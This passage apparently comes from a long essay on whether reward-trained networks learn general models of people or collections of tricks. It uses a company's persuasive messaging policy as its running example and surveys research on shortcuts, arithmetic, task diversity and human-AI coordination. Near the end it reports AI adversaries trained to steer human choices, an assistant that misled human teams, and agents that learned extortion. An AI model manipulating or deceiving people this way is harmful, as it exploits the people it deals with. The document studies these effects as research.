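In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described the same kind of failure, which they called "shortcut learning", in which a network solves its training task with cues that have little to do with the real problem. Real data are harder to analyse than artificial data because it's often unclear what counts as a separate cue. Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations had relied on partly synthetic images for this reason. They proposed a rigorous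 definition of simplicity bias and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

Shortcuts matter for a policy that deals with different kinds of people because some people are harder to predict than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* argues that a network can do worse on one group because that group is more complex for it, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. The company might collect as many records of people like the nurse as of anyone else and still get a policy that models well only the customers who are easier to predict.

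### Sums without an algorithm

Arithmetic is a useful test because the short solution is familiar. The method children learn for adding long numbers probably takes a few hundred bits to write down. A table of all additions with results up to 1,000 has about 500,000 entries of ten bits each, or five million bits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models and found neither the method nor such a table.

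Researchers gave language models arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of the computation with values from a different problem to see which parts affected the answer. In the second half of Llama-3-8B's layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely as the answer. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. The model answered 158 because many such neurons made that number more likely at the same time.

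An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons that matched a given pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums generally fell less.

The test is not quite fair to the schoolbook method, which works digit by digit, because these models receive a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged that models that read separate digits might work differently. Sums are also a tiny part of the text that language models learn from, so learning to add perfectly may have done little to reduce training error. Still, these models did not learn the schoolbook method, even though it is very short and was probably explained many times in their training texts.

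The models also learned something better than a patchwork. Each rule applies to many sums, and the rules combine, so the models can answer sums they have never seen. A message policy could work the same way. One neuron might make the policy more likely to include the helpline number when someone mentions losing money, and another might make it less likely to include a deadline when someone asks who is writing. Together, they could produce a good message even for someone as unusual as the nurse. The number of rules would grow with the number of signs, not with the number of combinations of person and offer. But the policy would have no single estimate of distrust connecting these signs, so a new sign would need a new rule.

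### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

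The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already used these quantities should learn to predict the force easily, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its output in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

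This doesn't prove that training missed the shortest solution to its original task. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so each planet moved in an ellipse, and a rule about ellipses could predict its position without using force. A planet's path also reveals very little about its own mass, so the network may have lacked information it needed. But it could have learned from the paths how force weakens with distance, and all five formulas got that wrong. For the company, the equivalent of the ellipse rule is one that predicts who accepts without representing their reasons.

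Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. The top move predicted by networks trained on game records was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers then trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict legal moves and lost the rest, as the theorems about memory would lead us to expect.

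The type of network mattered too. In a simpler task, a marker moved along a line with five positions. Each network was trained on a few examples of arbitrary labels for the positions, then tested on whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that ended in the same place. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78. Both had always chosen legal moves in the original task. The simplest solution for one kind of network may therefore not be the simplest for another.

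### Two networks that draw the same skull

Akarsh Kumar (not the Ramana Kumar who warned against human models), Clune and colleagues compared two networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). The networks had the same structure and drew the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15, with no particular goal. The researchers trained the second from random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the picture until the two skulls looked identical.

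In a network this small, one can display what each neuron computes as an image. The bred network became symmetrical in its early layers and stayed that way, and it used distinct neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network computed the left and right sides separately and became symmetrical only at its output. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

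Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart. For example, a message policy's estimate of trust would be unified if the policy used the same estimate for every offer, and also factored if that estimate didn't change with the offer's price.

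This is strong evidence that gradient descent can miss a well-organised solution even when the network is large enough for it. But it comes from only a few pictures, and general knowledge of skulls doesn't help a network that draws only one. The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but always got ten when the same numbers described chickens, ducks and geese. That suggests it had separate methods for counting objects and animals, although three attempts are very few.

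Kumar and colleagues also point out that the most compressed representation may not be the most useful one. The shortest description of a single skull doesn't need a separate control for opening its mouth. Similarly, a highly compressed message policy might have no separate estimate of trust that engineers could find or adjust.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later paper on the same idea, attributes the problem to the rarity of unified representations among all those that solve a given task. This complicates the argument from random networks. Simple functions are common because many settings of the weights produce them, but most settings that produce a given function may represent it in a fragmented way. On the other hand, a compact solution can leave many weights unused and free to take any value, which makes it easier to find. The experiments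 with random networks recorded only the networks' outputs, so they can't show which effect is larger.

### How early tricks get in the way

Gradient descent changes a policy in small steps, so whatever the policy learns first affects what it can learn later. Consider the newspaper offer, which wary customers accept 6 per cent of the time with a helpline number and 2 per cent of the time with a deadline. If the policy chooses the helpline with probability π, training increases its preference for the helpline at a rate proportional to

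π (1 − π) × (0.06 − 0.02)

The rate is 0.01 at the start, when π is 0.5. Suppose that most customers are trusting and that the policy has learned from them to send nearly everyone the deadline. If π has also fallen to 0.01 for wary customers, the rate is only about 0.0004, or 25 times lower. The policy almost never sends the helpline number, so it gets very little evidence that wary people prefer it. The company could reduce this problem by choosing some messages at random.

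The same thing happens when a network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. With a standard measure of error, the push from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, an untrained network starts with a push of about 0.5. Once a trick has raised p to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so a general solution that gives the same answer gets a fiftieth of the original push. Examples on which the trick fails still push hard, but if there are only a few, the network can memorise their answers.

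Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple network. As the weights for the easy cue grew, the weights for a more complex but equally reliable cue stayed close to their random starting values, because the easy cue was already enough for the task.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar history in the language model Pythia-6.9B, using copies its developers had published from many stages of training. They compared copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of rules developed gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution to the model's performance. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a proper algorithm developing alongside the rules. The researchers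 suggested that training may produce simple strategies early and then keep reinforcing them.

The bred skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The other network was trained from the start to reproduce the finished picture, and it learned the two sides separately. Gradient descent may not be the only cause. In a 2011 experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with a fixed target picture, and the resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Working towards a fixed target may itself encourage untidy solutions, and the company's policy also has a fixed target.

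### Whether more training tidies things up

Supporters of the compression argument can reply that a network will eventually replace its tricks with something more general. The best evidence for this is grokking, a late switch from memorising to a general rule, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of calculations, such as clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 = 3. At first, the networks memorised the entries they had seen and did badly on the others. Long after they had learned the training entries, they began to get the others right too. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network of this kind in 2023 and found that it had learned a real algorithm. They suggested that training might include a final stage that removes the memorised answers.

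Weight decay can explain why a network would change after it has stopped making mistakes. Training then minimises

error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose memorising the table takes weights whose squares sum to 2,000, while the general rule takes 500. If λ is 0.001, the penalties are 2.0 and 0.5. Once both solutions give the right answers, the difference in penalties favours the general rule, and there is no longer much error to push the other way. But according to Kumar and colleagues, Nanda's team found that grokking depends on the precise strength of the weight decay and the amount of data, so it may not happen reliably in larger systems.

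Making models larger hasn't clearly solved the problem. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of arithmetic in Llama-3-70B as in Llama-3-8B, which has about a ninth as many weights. GPT-4 could count both animals and stationery, and Kumar and colleagues thought it might have merged its separate methods. It might instead have kept them and learned more. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of a Claude model that added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates. Newer models may give better answers, but that wouldn't show that they had found the short solution, because the network trained to draw the skull also produced a perfect image.

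Regularization, which means using penalties and other measures to discourage complicated solutions, did not stop the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments from ignoring the complex cues. Shah and colleagues tried weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Combining several networks and training on examples designed to mislead the networks did not help either. Nikankin and colleagues were unsure whether regularization would improve arithmetic in language models. In Pythia, 120,000 further steps of training strengthened the rules instead of replacing them.

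These results are consistent with grokking if what matters is how much a trick adds to the weight penalty. A memorised table needs many large weights, so weight decay favours a general rule that can replace it. The simple cue in the experiments by Shah and colleagues needed very little weight, so replacing it would barely have lowered the penalty. Similarly, weight decay might merge thousands of separate rules in the company's policy into a shared model of psychology, but it would do little to remove "offer ends tonight", which is short and works on most people.

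Engineers can also encourage tidier solutions directly. Kumar and colleagues suggest removing surplus neurons and then retraining the network. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a training term that rewards regular internal patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks. Vafa and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into its structure. Designers can only use that approach if they already know a good part of the answer. The company gave its policy no facts about psychology, so the company would have to rely on the variety of its customers to make a general solution worthwhile.

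## How much variety is needed before a network generalizes

Researchers can test part of the compression argument without human subjects. If the argument is right, a network trained on a few tasks should memorise them, and one trained on enough different tasks should find a method that also works on new ones.

Suppose the retired nurse's record lists the last ten offers she received and her answers. After training, the policy's weights no longer change, but it could still use those ten answers to choose the eleventh message. This is in-context learning, in which a network adapts to a new task from examples in its input. The policy could do it by comparing her answers with those of every kind of customer in its training data and treating her like the closest match. It could also infer from her answers what she responds to, which would help even if she resembled no customer in the training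 data.

### A threshold in simple regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied a problem for which both methods have exact formulas. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs, x, and an output, y. The researchers computed y by multiplying each input by the matching number in w, adding up the results and including some noise. The network had to predict each y from the examples before it. In the company's case, w would record how strongly a customer reacts to each of eight features of a message, x would be the message and y would be the reaction.

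The researchers drew M such lists at random and trained a transformer on those M tasks only, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then compared its predictions with those of two rivals. The memorising predictor stores all M lists and averages them, giving each list a weight proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which stores no tasks and estimates w as

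ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. No method does better when w can be any random list.

In a made-up case with a single hidden number, the memorising predictor has stored 0.5 and 2, but the new task's number is 1.2. The inputs 1 and 2 therefore give outputs of 1.2 and 2.4. With σ² at 0.25, as in the experiment, ridge regression estimates the hidden number as 1.14, and the memorising predictor estimates it as 0.77. After ten examples of this kind, ridge regression reaches 1.19, while the memorising predictor has converged to 0.50, the closer of its two stored numbers.

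With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it increasingly outperformed that predictor on new tasks and approached ridge regression. To find where the switch happened, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more data from the same tasks. The extra data made its predictions more like the memorising predictor's below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression's above it. At 32,768 tasks, each task had appeared about 3,900 times in the standard training run, yet the network handled unseen tasks about as well as ridge regression did.

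Training did not reward this directly, since the memorising predictor would have had a lower error on the training tasks. A preference for short solutions could explain it, because storing 32,768 lists of eight numbers at 16 bits each takes about 4.2 million bits, while the ridge formula takes very few. The transformer might instead have stored the tasks imprecisely, so Raventós and colleagues also compared it with a memorising predictor that replaces each stored list with a range of similar ones. Even with the best width for that range, this predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

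The threshold depended on the tasks and the network. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks when each task had 8 hidden numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, so it roughly doubled each time the count of hidden numbers doubled. The number of possible tasks grows far faster. If each hidden number could take only three values, 8 numbers would allow 6,561 combinations and 32 would allow about 2 × 10¹⁵. This supports the compression argument, because it suggests that a network can learn how people vary along many traits without being trained on every combination.

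A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the larger network did not change its threshold. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. A company that trains a bigger policy might therefore need a wider variety of customers before the policy generalises.

### Fit against complexity

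Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the switch as a trade-off between how well a method fits the training data and how complex it is. They found the switch in regression and in two other settings. In one, the network predicts the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, based on the earlier draws. A memorising predictor compares those draws with the urns from training, while a general predictor counts how often each type has appeared and adds one to every count. In the other setting, the network labels an item that resembles one of the labelled examples in its input. It can either recall the item's label from training or copy the label of the most similar example.

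The researchers' formula gives the log odds of memorising, which are positive when a network should behave more like the memorising predictor and negative when it should behave more like the general one:

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average error is on the training tasks. ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues ran ordinary compression programs on each predictor's code and stored data, then raised the compressed size to the power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour. The formula matched the networks' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression.

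This is some of the best evidence that description length helps determine what a network learns. But without raising the compressed size to the power β, the formula penalised complexity much more sharply than the networks did, so real training seems to favour short solutions less strongly than a simple count of bits would suggest. The formula also compares only methods that researchers already know about, so it can't show that training would find a general psychology if one existed.

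A network may also have more than two methods available. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on sequences in which each state depends on the one before. These networks could memorise or generalise, and could do either using how often each state appears or how often one state follows another, which makes four methods. With few training sequences to tell apart, the network briefly memorised using how often each state appears, then moved to the more accurate statistic, how often one state follows another. A message policy might similarly learn how often a customer accepts before learning how her answer depends on the previous message.

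### When more training brings memorising back

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the complexity penalty stays the same as training continues, while the first term, which measures fit to the training tasks, keeps growing. If memorising fits those tasks even slightly better, the network should eventually memorise. This happened at intermediate levels of diversity, where networks first approached the general predictor, then moved back towards the memorising one and became worse at new tasks.

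The minimum description length principle leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the company's policy has a general model of psychology but could predict familiar customers slightly better by also storing the quirks of each kind of customer. Each kind's quirks take 50 bits to store and reduce error by 0.01 bits per message, so storing them shortens the total description only after 5,000 messages to that kind. With 1,000 kinds, that takes five million messages. If the same five million messages were spread over 2,000 kinds, each kind would receive only 2,500, and storing the quirks would make the total description longer. More data about each kind of customer therefore favours memorising, so spreading the same data over more kinds favours the general solution.

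In real networks, variety delayed memorising by more than this calculation implies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time until a network returned to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks. One reason is that, because of α, the advantage in fit grows more slowly than the number of training steps. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time needed to overcome it. The memorising predictor's advantage also shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and if the two predictors end up giving almost the same answers, the network may never return to memorising. Wider networks, however, had a weaker complexity penalty and memorised more.

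Researchers disagree about whether long training leads a network to memorise when variety is high. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for two million steps, four times as long as before, and the threshold did not move. Above it, the network's predictions kept getting closer to those of ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues replied that this doesn't rule out a drift towards memorising. In their own experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks came closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but approached the memorising one faster. They thought every network they examined would probably return to memorising with enough training.

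That prediction goes beyond their data, since the runs stopped at 100,000 steps. With a constant learning rate (the size of each training update), the drift tended to level off before the networks fully matched the memorising predictor. The task counts, 256 and 512, are also well below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues measured, although the two groups trained their networks differently. The return to memorising is well supported at moderate variety, but nobody has shown that it happens with tens of thousands of tasks.

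Grokking, in which a network memorises first and switches to a general rule late in training, seems to be the reverse of what happened in the regression experiments. This may be because the general rule in grokking fits the training data as well as the memorised answers do. In the regression experiments, the memorising predictor was slightly better even on new examples of the training tasks, and longer training made that advantage matter more.

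The company could run into the same problem if it kept training on a fixed set of customers. Those customers would accept more often while the policy became worse with people unlike them, and an average over existing customers would not show the decline. The company could detect it by testing the policy on kinds of people left out of training. A steady supply of new kinds of customers might also prevent the problem, because the policy would keep earning reward for handling unfamiliar people. The regression networks' training provided no such reward, since it never included a new task.

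### Varied partners in a kitchen

Experiments with games come closer to dealing with people, because the network has to act alongside a partner. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Both receive the same reward for each soup, so neither gains from the other's mistakes.

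Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others trained within a population of agents. A third type trained with a human model, a network that had learned to copy people's moves from recorded games. The researchers had about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They used half of each kitchen's data for this model and the other half for a second model that stood in for people during tests.

Agents trained with themselves scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the stand-in for people. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. Agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher on average than either of the other two types, although in two kitchens they only roughly matched the better of those two.

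Carroll and colleagues attributed the gain to adaptation. In one kitchen, the self-trained agent used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with a human model used both pots. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent trained with a human model kept to the shorter route when fetching soup but often followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions. The self-trained agents usually moved as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

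The agent is adapting to what its partner is doing at the moment, and a single rule such as "if someone is coming this way, go the other way" could produce much of this behavior. The experiment doesn't show that the agent worked out what kind of person it was playing with. In each kitchen, it trained with a single model of average human play, which did little to teach it to distinguish between people.

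Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model behaved more randomly than a trained agent and so simply prepared its partner for more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also make agents more robust but had not solved the problem. But they acknowledged that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

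In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 agents separately by self-play in the cooking game Overcooked. They saved each agent at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 saved versions. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population of agents, or with a model of human play, and participants preferred playing with it. The model of human play had learned from only a few games per kitchen, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

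The researchers also varied the pool of partners to find out which differences mattered. In some pools, the partners differed in network size and in whether they had memory. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with a model of human play and with partners that acted at random.

| Partners in training | With the human model | With random partners |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, one network design | 4.7 | 1.0 |
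| Fully trained, four network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Three skill levels, one network design | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, four network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

The first two pools both had 32 partners, so the improvement from 4.7 to 7.0 came from differences between partners, not from their number. Including partners of different skill levels helped much more, and once the pool had them, adding more network designs brought no further improvement.

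The experiment by Strouse and colleagues doesn't show whether the new agent adapted to individual partners. The agent moved more than the others in most kitchens, which suggests fewer collisions, and it used the two pots almost equally, choosing its preferred pot 55.5 per cent of the time. An agent that recognised each partner's habits could play this way, but so could one that alternated between pots with everyone. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the agent's choices in the same kitchen state depend on what its partner did earlier.

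### Inferring a partner's strategy

An agent that plays with more varied partners can even become less adaptive. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a 16-round guessing game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob either guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or passes for no points. He then learns the true number. Each Alice has a private code, such as signal A for 1 and signal C for 2, which Bob can learn in the first few rounds and use in the rest.

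As the number of Alices in training grew, a single network that learned to play Bob had increasing trouble adapting and settled on one fixed policy for all of them. This happened even though only 24 codes give each number its own signal, and Bob can learn any of them by remembering which number followed each signal. If the codes are equally common, Bob loses half a point on average when he guesses without knowing the code, so a Bob who treats every Alice alike does best by always passing.

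Ni and colleagues thought the fixed policy was a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. To adapt, a network has to learn several strategies and remember evidence about its partner, and neither ability is much use without the other. Training did not find the general solution in this game, even though it was short and earned more reward.

To fix this, the researchers sorted the partners into groups and trained a specialist policy for each. A separate network then inferred a new partner's intentions and selected the specialist for the most similar group. In Overcooked, this did better than a single policy, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners. The system adapts to individuals only by assigning each one to a group. It is closer to a collection of tricks with a good selection rule than to a general model of psychology, and the designers built the selection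 rule themselves.

Under other conditions, ordinary training has produced adaptation without a built-in selector. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple opponent defined by five probabilities: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and never told the agent which opponent it faced.

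One such opponent always cooperates, so the best reply is to defect every time. Another cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, which makes steady cooperation more profitable. An agent that only cooperates can't tell the two apart, because both cooperate back. It has to defect once to find out which one it is playing. In the clearest case here of adaptation to individuals, Weis and colleagues tested agents trained against the random opponents and found that their play moved towards the best reply to each opponent within a single game.

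Weis and colleagues also showed that the learning agents came to cooperate with each other when they also faced a variety of simple, unidentified opponents. Without those opponents, or when the researchers revealed who each opponent was, the learning agents ended up defecting. Variety may have worked better here than in the guessing game because the simple opponents came from a continuous range, so the agents couldn't memorise a fixed list of them. It may also have helped that the agents had 100 rounds to use what they learned, and that one of the two training methods explicitly taught them to predict what would happen next.

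The ability to adapt also made agents exploitable. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the reward. People also adapt to whoever they are dealing with, so a policy trained on long interactions with them might learn to influence how they adapt as well as predict their next response.

Designers can also build in something close to a human simulator. In *MetaMind* (2026), Wang, Shelim and colleagues trained agents for tasks in the strategy game StarCraft to infer their own goals and beliefs from their own actions. The agents then used the same method to infer others' goals and beliefs, which helped them win more often than comparable agents without it. But the designers chose this method, so its success doesn't show that varied partners would lead a network to discover it. The company's policy has also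 never received offers itself, so it couldn't learn about customers in this way.

### How people differ from these tasks

In the experiments where variety worked best, the tasks had a compact structure that the researchers had chosen. Eight numbers define each regression task, and five define each opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. The tasks differ only in those numbers, so a method that estimates them works for every task. If people's reactions have a similar structure, training on a moderate number of customer types might be enough. If not, more variety would mostly give the policy more exceptions to memorise.

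The regression tasks also have no single solution that works well across all of them. Positive and negative values of w are equally likely, so the best single guess for w is zero, which gives the same prediction for every input. A policy that can influence most people with one strategy may need much more variety in training than a regression network before learning how people differ improves its results.

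The variety in a set of real people is hard to measure. Raventós and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows how to divide language models' training text into separate tasks, and the same is true of customers. Still, the company could look for a threshold by training several policies on the same number of messages each, spread over 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 groups of customers, and testing each policy on groups that were not in its training data. If acceptances in the new groups rose sharply beyond some number of training groups, and kept rising when the policies trained for longer on the same groups, that would resemble the regression result.

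## What human responses can teach, and what pretraining already supplies

Even a company with thousands of kinds of customers learns little from any one answer, because customers only say yes or no. If a fraction p of them accept, one answer carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information on average. This is 1 bit if half of them accept, 0.47 bits if one in ten does and 0.29 bits if one in twenty does. At an acceptance rate of 10 per cent, a million answers carry at most about 470,000 bits, less than half the length of the million-bit psychology in the earlier example. Rarer reactions carry even less. Users of the chatbot that Han and colleagues trained gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, so a million messages would yield at most about 11,400 bits.

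### What one answer is worth

Much of this information is useless for psychology because it reflects chance, such as whether the customer was in a hurry. A model of people can offset its own length only by making answers easier to predict. Suppose half the customers accept 15 per cent of the time and the other half 5 per cent. The uncertainty per answer is 0.469 bits for a policy that can't tell the two groups apart and 0.448 bits for one that can. That saves 0.021 bits per answer, so if a model took a million bits and did nothing but tell the groups apart, it would need about 48 million answers to offset its length.

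Richer feedback helps, since a rating from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits and a typed reply can carry far more. But a policy that learns only from its reward receives the reply as an input, and its training doesn't directly reward it for predicting what people will write.

The comparison with a million bits also assumes that the learner starts by treating all policies of that length as equally likely. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, and 470,000 bits of data would not rule out at least 2^530,000. Real networks favour some policies over others. If a learner gives the right psychology a starting probability of P, it needs only about log₂(1/P) bits from the data. Suppose the network's design already favours policies that combine a few stable traits, so that P is 2^−50,000. At 0.021 bits per answer, about 2.4 million answers would then be enough. This is equivalent to describing the same psychology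 in a more suitable language, using 50,000 bits instead of a million.

A helpful inductive bias therefore greatly weakens the data objection, but that bias needs a source. The bias of random networks towards simple functions is general, and could just as well favour a crude model of human psychology over an accurate one.

### How much data models of people have needed

Engineers can supply a bias by hand. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), measured how much this saves. They simulated a robot car in the middle of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead of it in the middle and right lanes and another driver behind it. The robot did best if it moved into the left lane in front of the driver, who would slow down to make room. The researchers compared three ways of learning to do this:

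- A model-free robot learned what to do directly from its reward, as the company's policy does, and never predicted the driver's moves.
- A black-box robot trained a neural network to predict the driver's moves, then planned with the predictions.
- A theory-of-mind robot assumed that the driver was pursuing a fixed list of aims, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learned only how much each aim counted.

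The theory-of-mind robot could merge in front of the driver before it had any data on how drivers respond to robots, because its assumptions implied that people brake to avoid a crash. The black-box robot needed about ten times as much data to do as well, and only managed it when the researchers showed it examples of the best manoeuvre. When it collected its own data, it never improved. It predicted that the driver would not give way, so it waited and never saw a driver give way. The model-free robot did much worse than the others, even with several orders of magnitude more data.

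The first simulated driver followed exactly the assumptions that Swamy and colleagues had built into the theory-of-mind robot. They then changed the driver, for instance by adding blind spots or a wish to stay ahead of the robot. The theory-of-mind robot usually still did better, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down, which happened to make up for a planner that didn't look far enough ahead. The researchers expected black-box models to win in general, given enough of the right data. They had also tried a task in which the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so the robot didn't need an accurate model of the driver.

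Models learned from data on real people have sometimes worked better than models based on psychological theory. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a competition in which researchers trained models on people's choices between 210 pairs of gambles. Fairly generic machine learning predicted the choices better than psychological theories did. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant tried to mislead human teams and did more damage when it planned with a model learned from data than with one based on cognitive theory, though only 25 teams took part.

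### Practising on a stand-in

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs, called adversaries, that steer people's choices. They considered it "unfeasible" to train the adversaries on live people, because people respond slowly and training needs many samples. Instead, they first trained a small network, the learner model, to predict what people do in a task. They then trained the adversary against the learner model before using it on people.

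In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which square would carry a reward on each turn. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square while trying to make people prefer one of them. The researchers trained the learner model on the choices of 484 people. If each person made 100 choices, as in the simulated games, the data contained at most 48,400 bits. The researchers considered networks with only 3 to 10 cells, which implies a few hundred weights at most. The resulting adversary got 157 new people to choose the target square 70 per cent of the time. One of its tactics was to place rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it, so that they would miss those rewards.

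The adversary had learned something specific to people. When it was used on a simple learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the preferred square only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm reached 73 per cent against it, but only 58 per cent against the model of people.

In another task, people pressed a key for a common shape and held back for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but received no information about the person playing. It raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7, so a single schedule worked without tailoring. A third adversary played a trust game, in which people invest money and the other player decides how much to pay back. After practising on a model fitted to just 232 people, it repaid generously in the early rounds and then kept more and more.

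These learner models are tiny compared with the million bits in the worked example, but each covers only one task and couldn't predict how the same people would respond to an electricity offer. Dezfouli and colleagues also chose to build a model of people, so their success doesn't show that a policy would form one from reward alone. It does suggest why one would be useful. The researchers compared adversaries after up to 900,000 training steps. If every step had needed a choice from a live person, that would have taken 9,000 people making 100 choices each, almost 20 times as many as the learner model required.

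### A model of 160 experiments

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to build one model of many human decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. They kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

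They then tested how well Centaur predicted each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices. The table shows the average error, measured as negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
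| Three options to choose from instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

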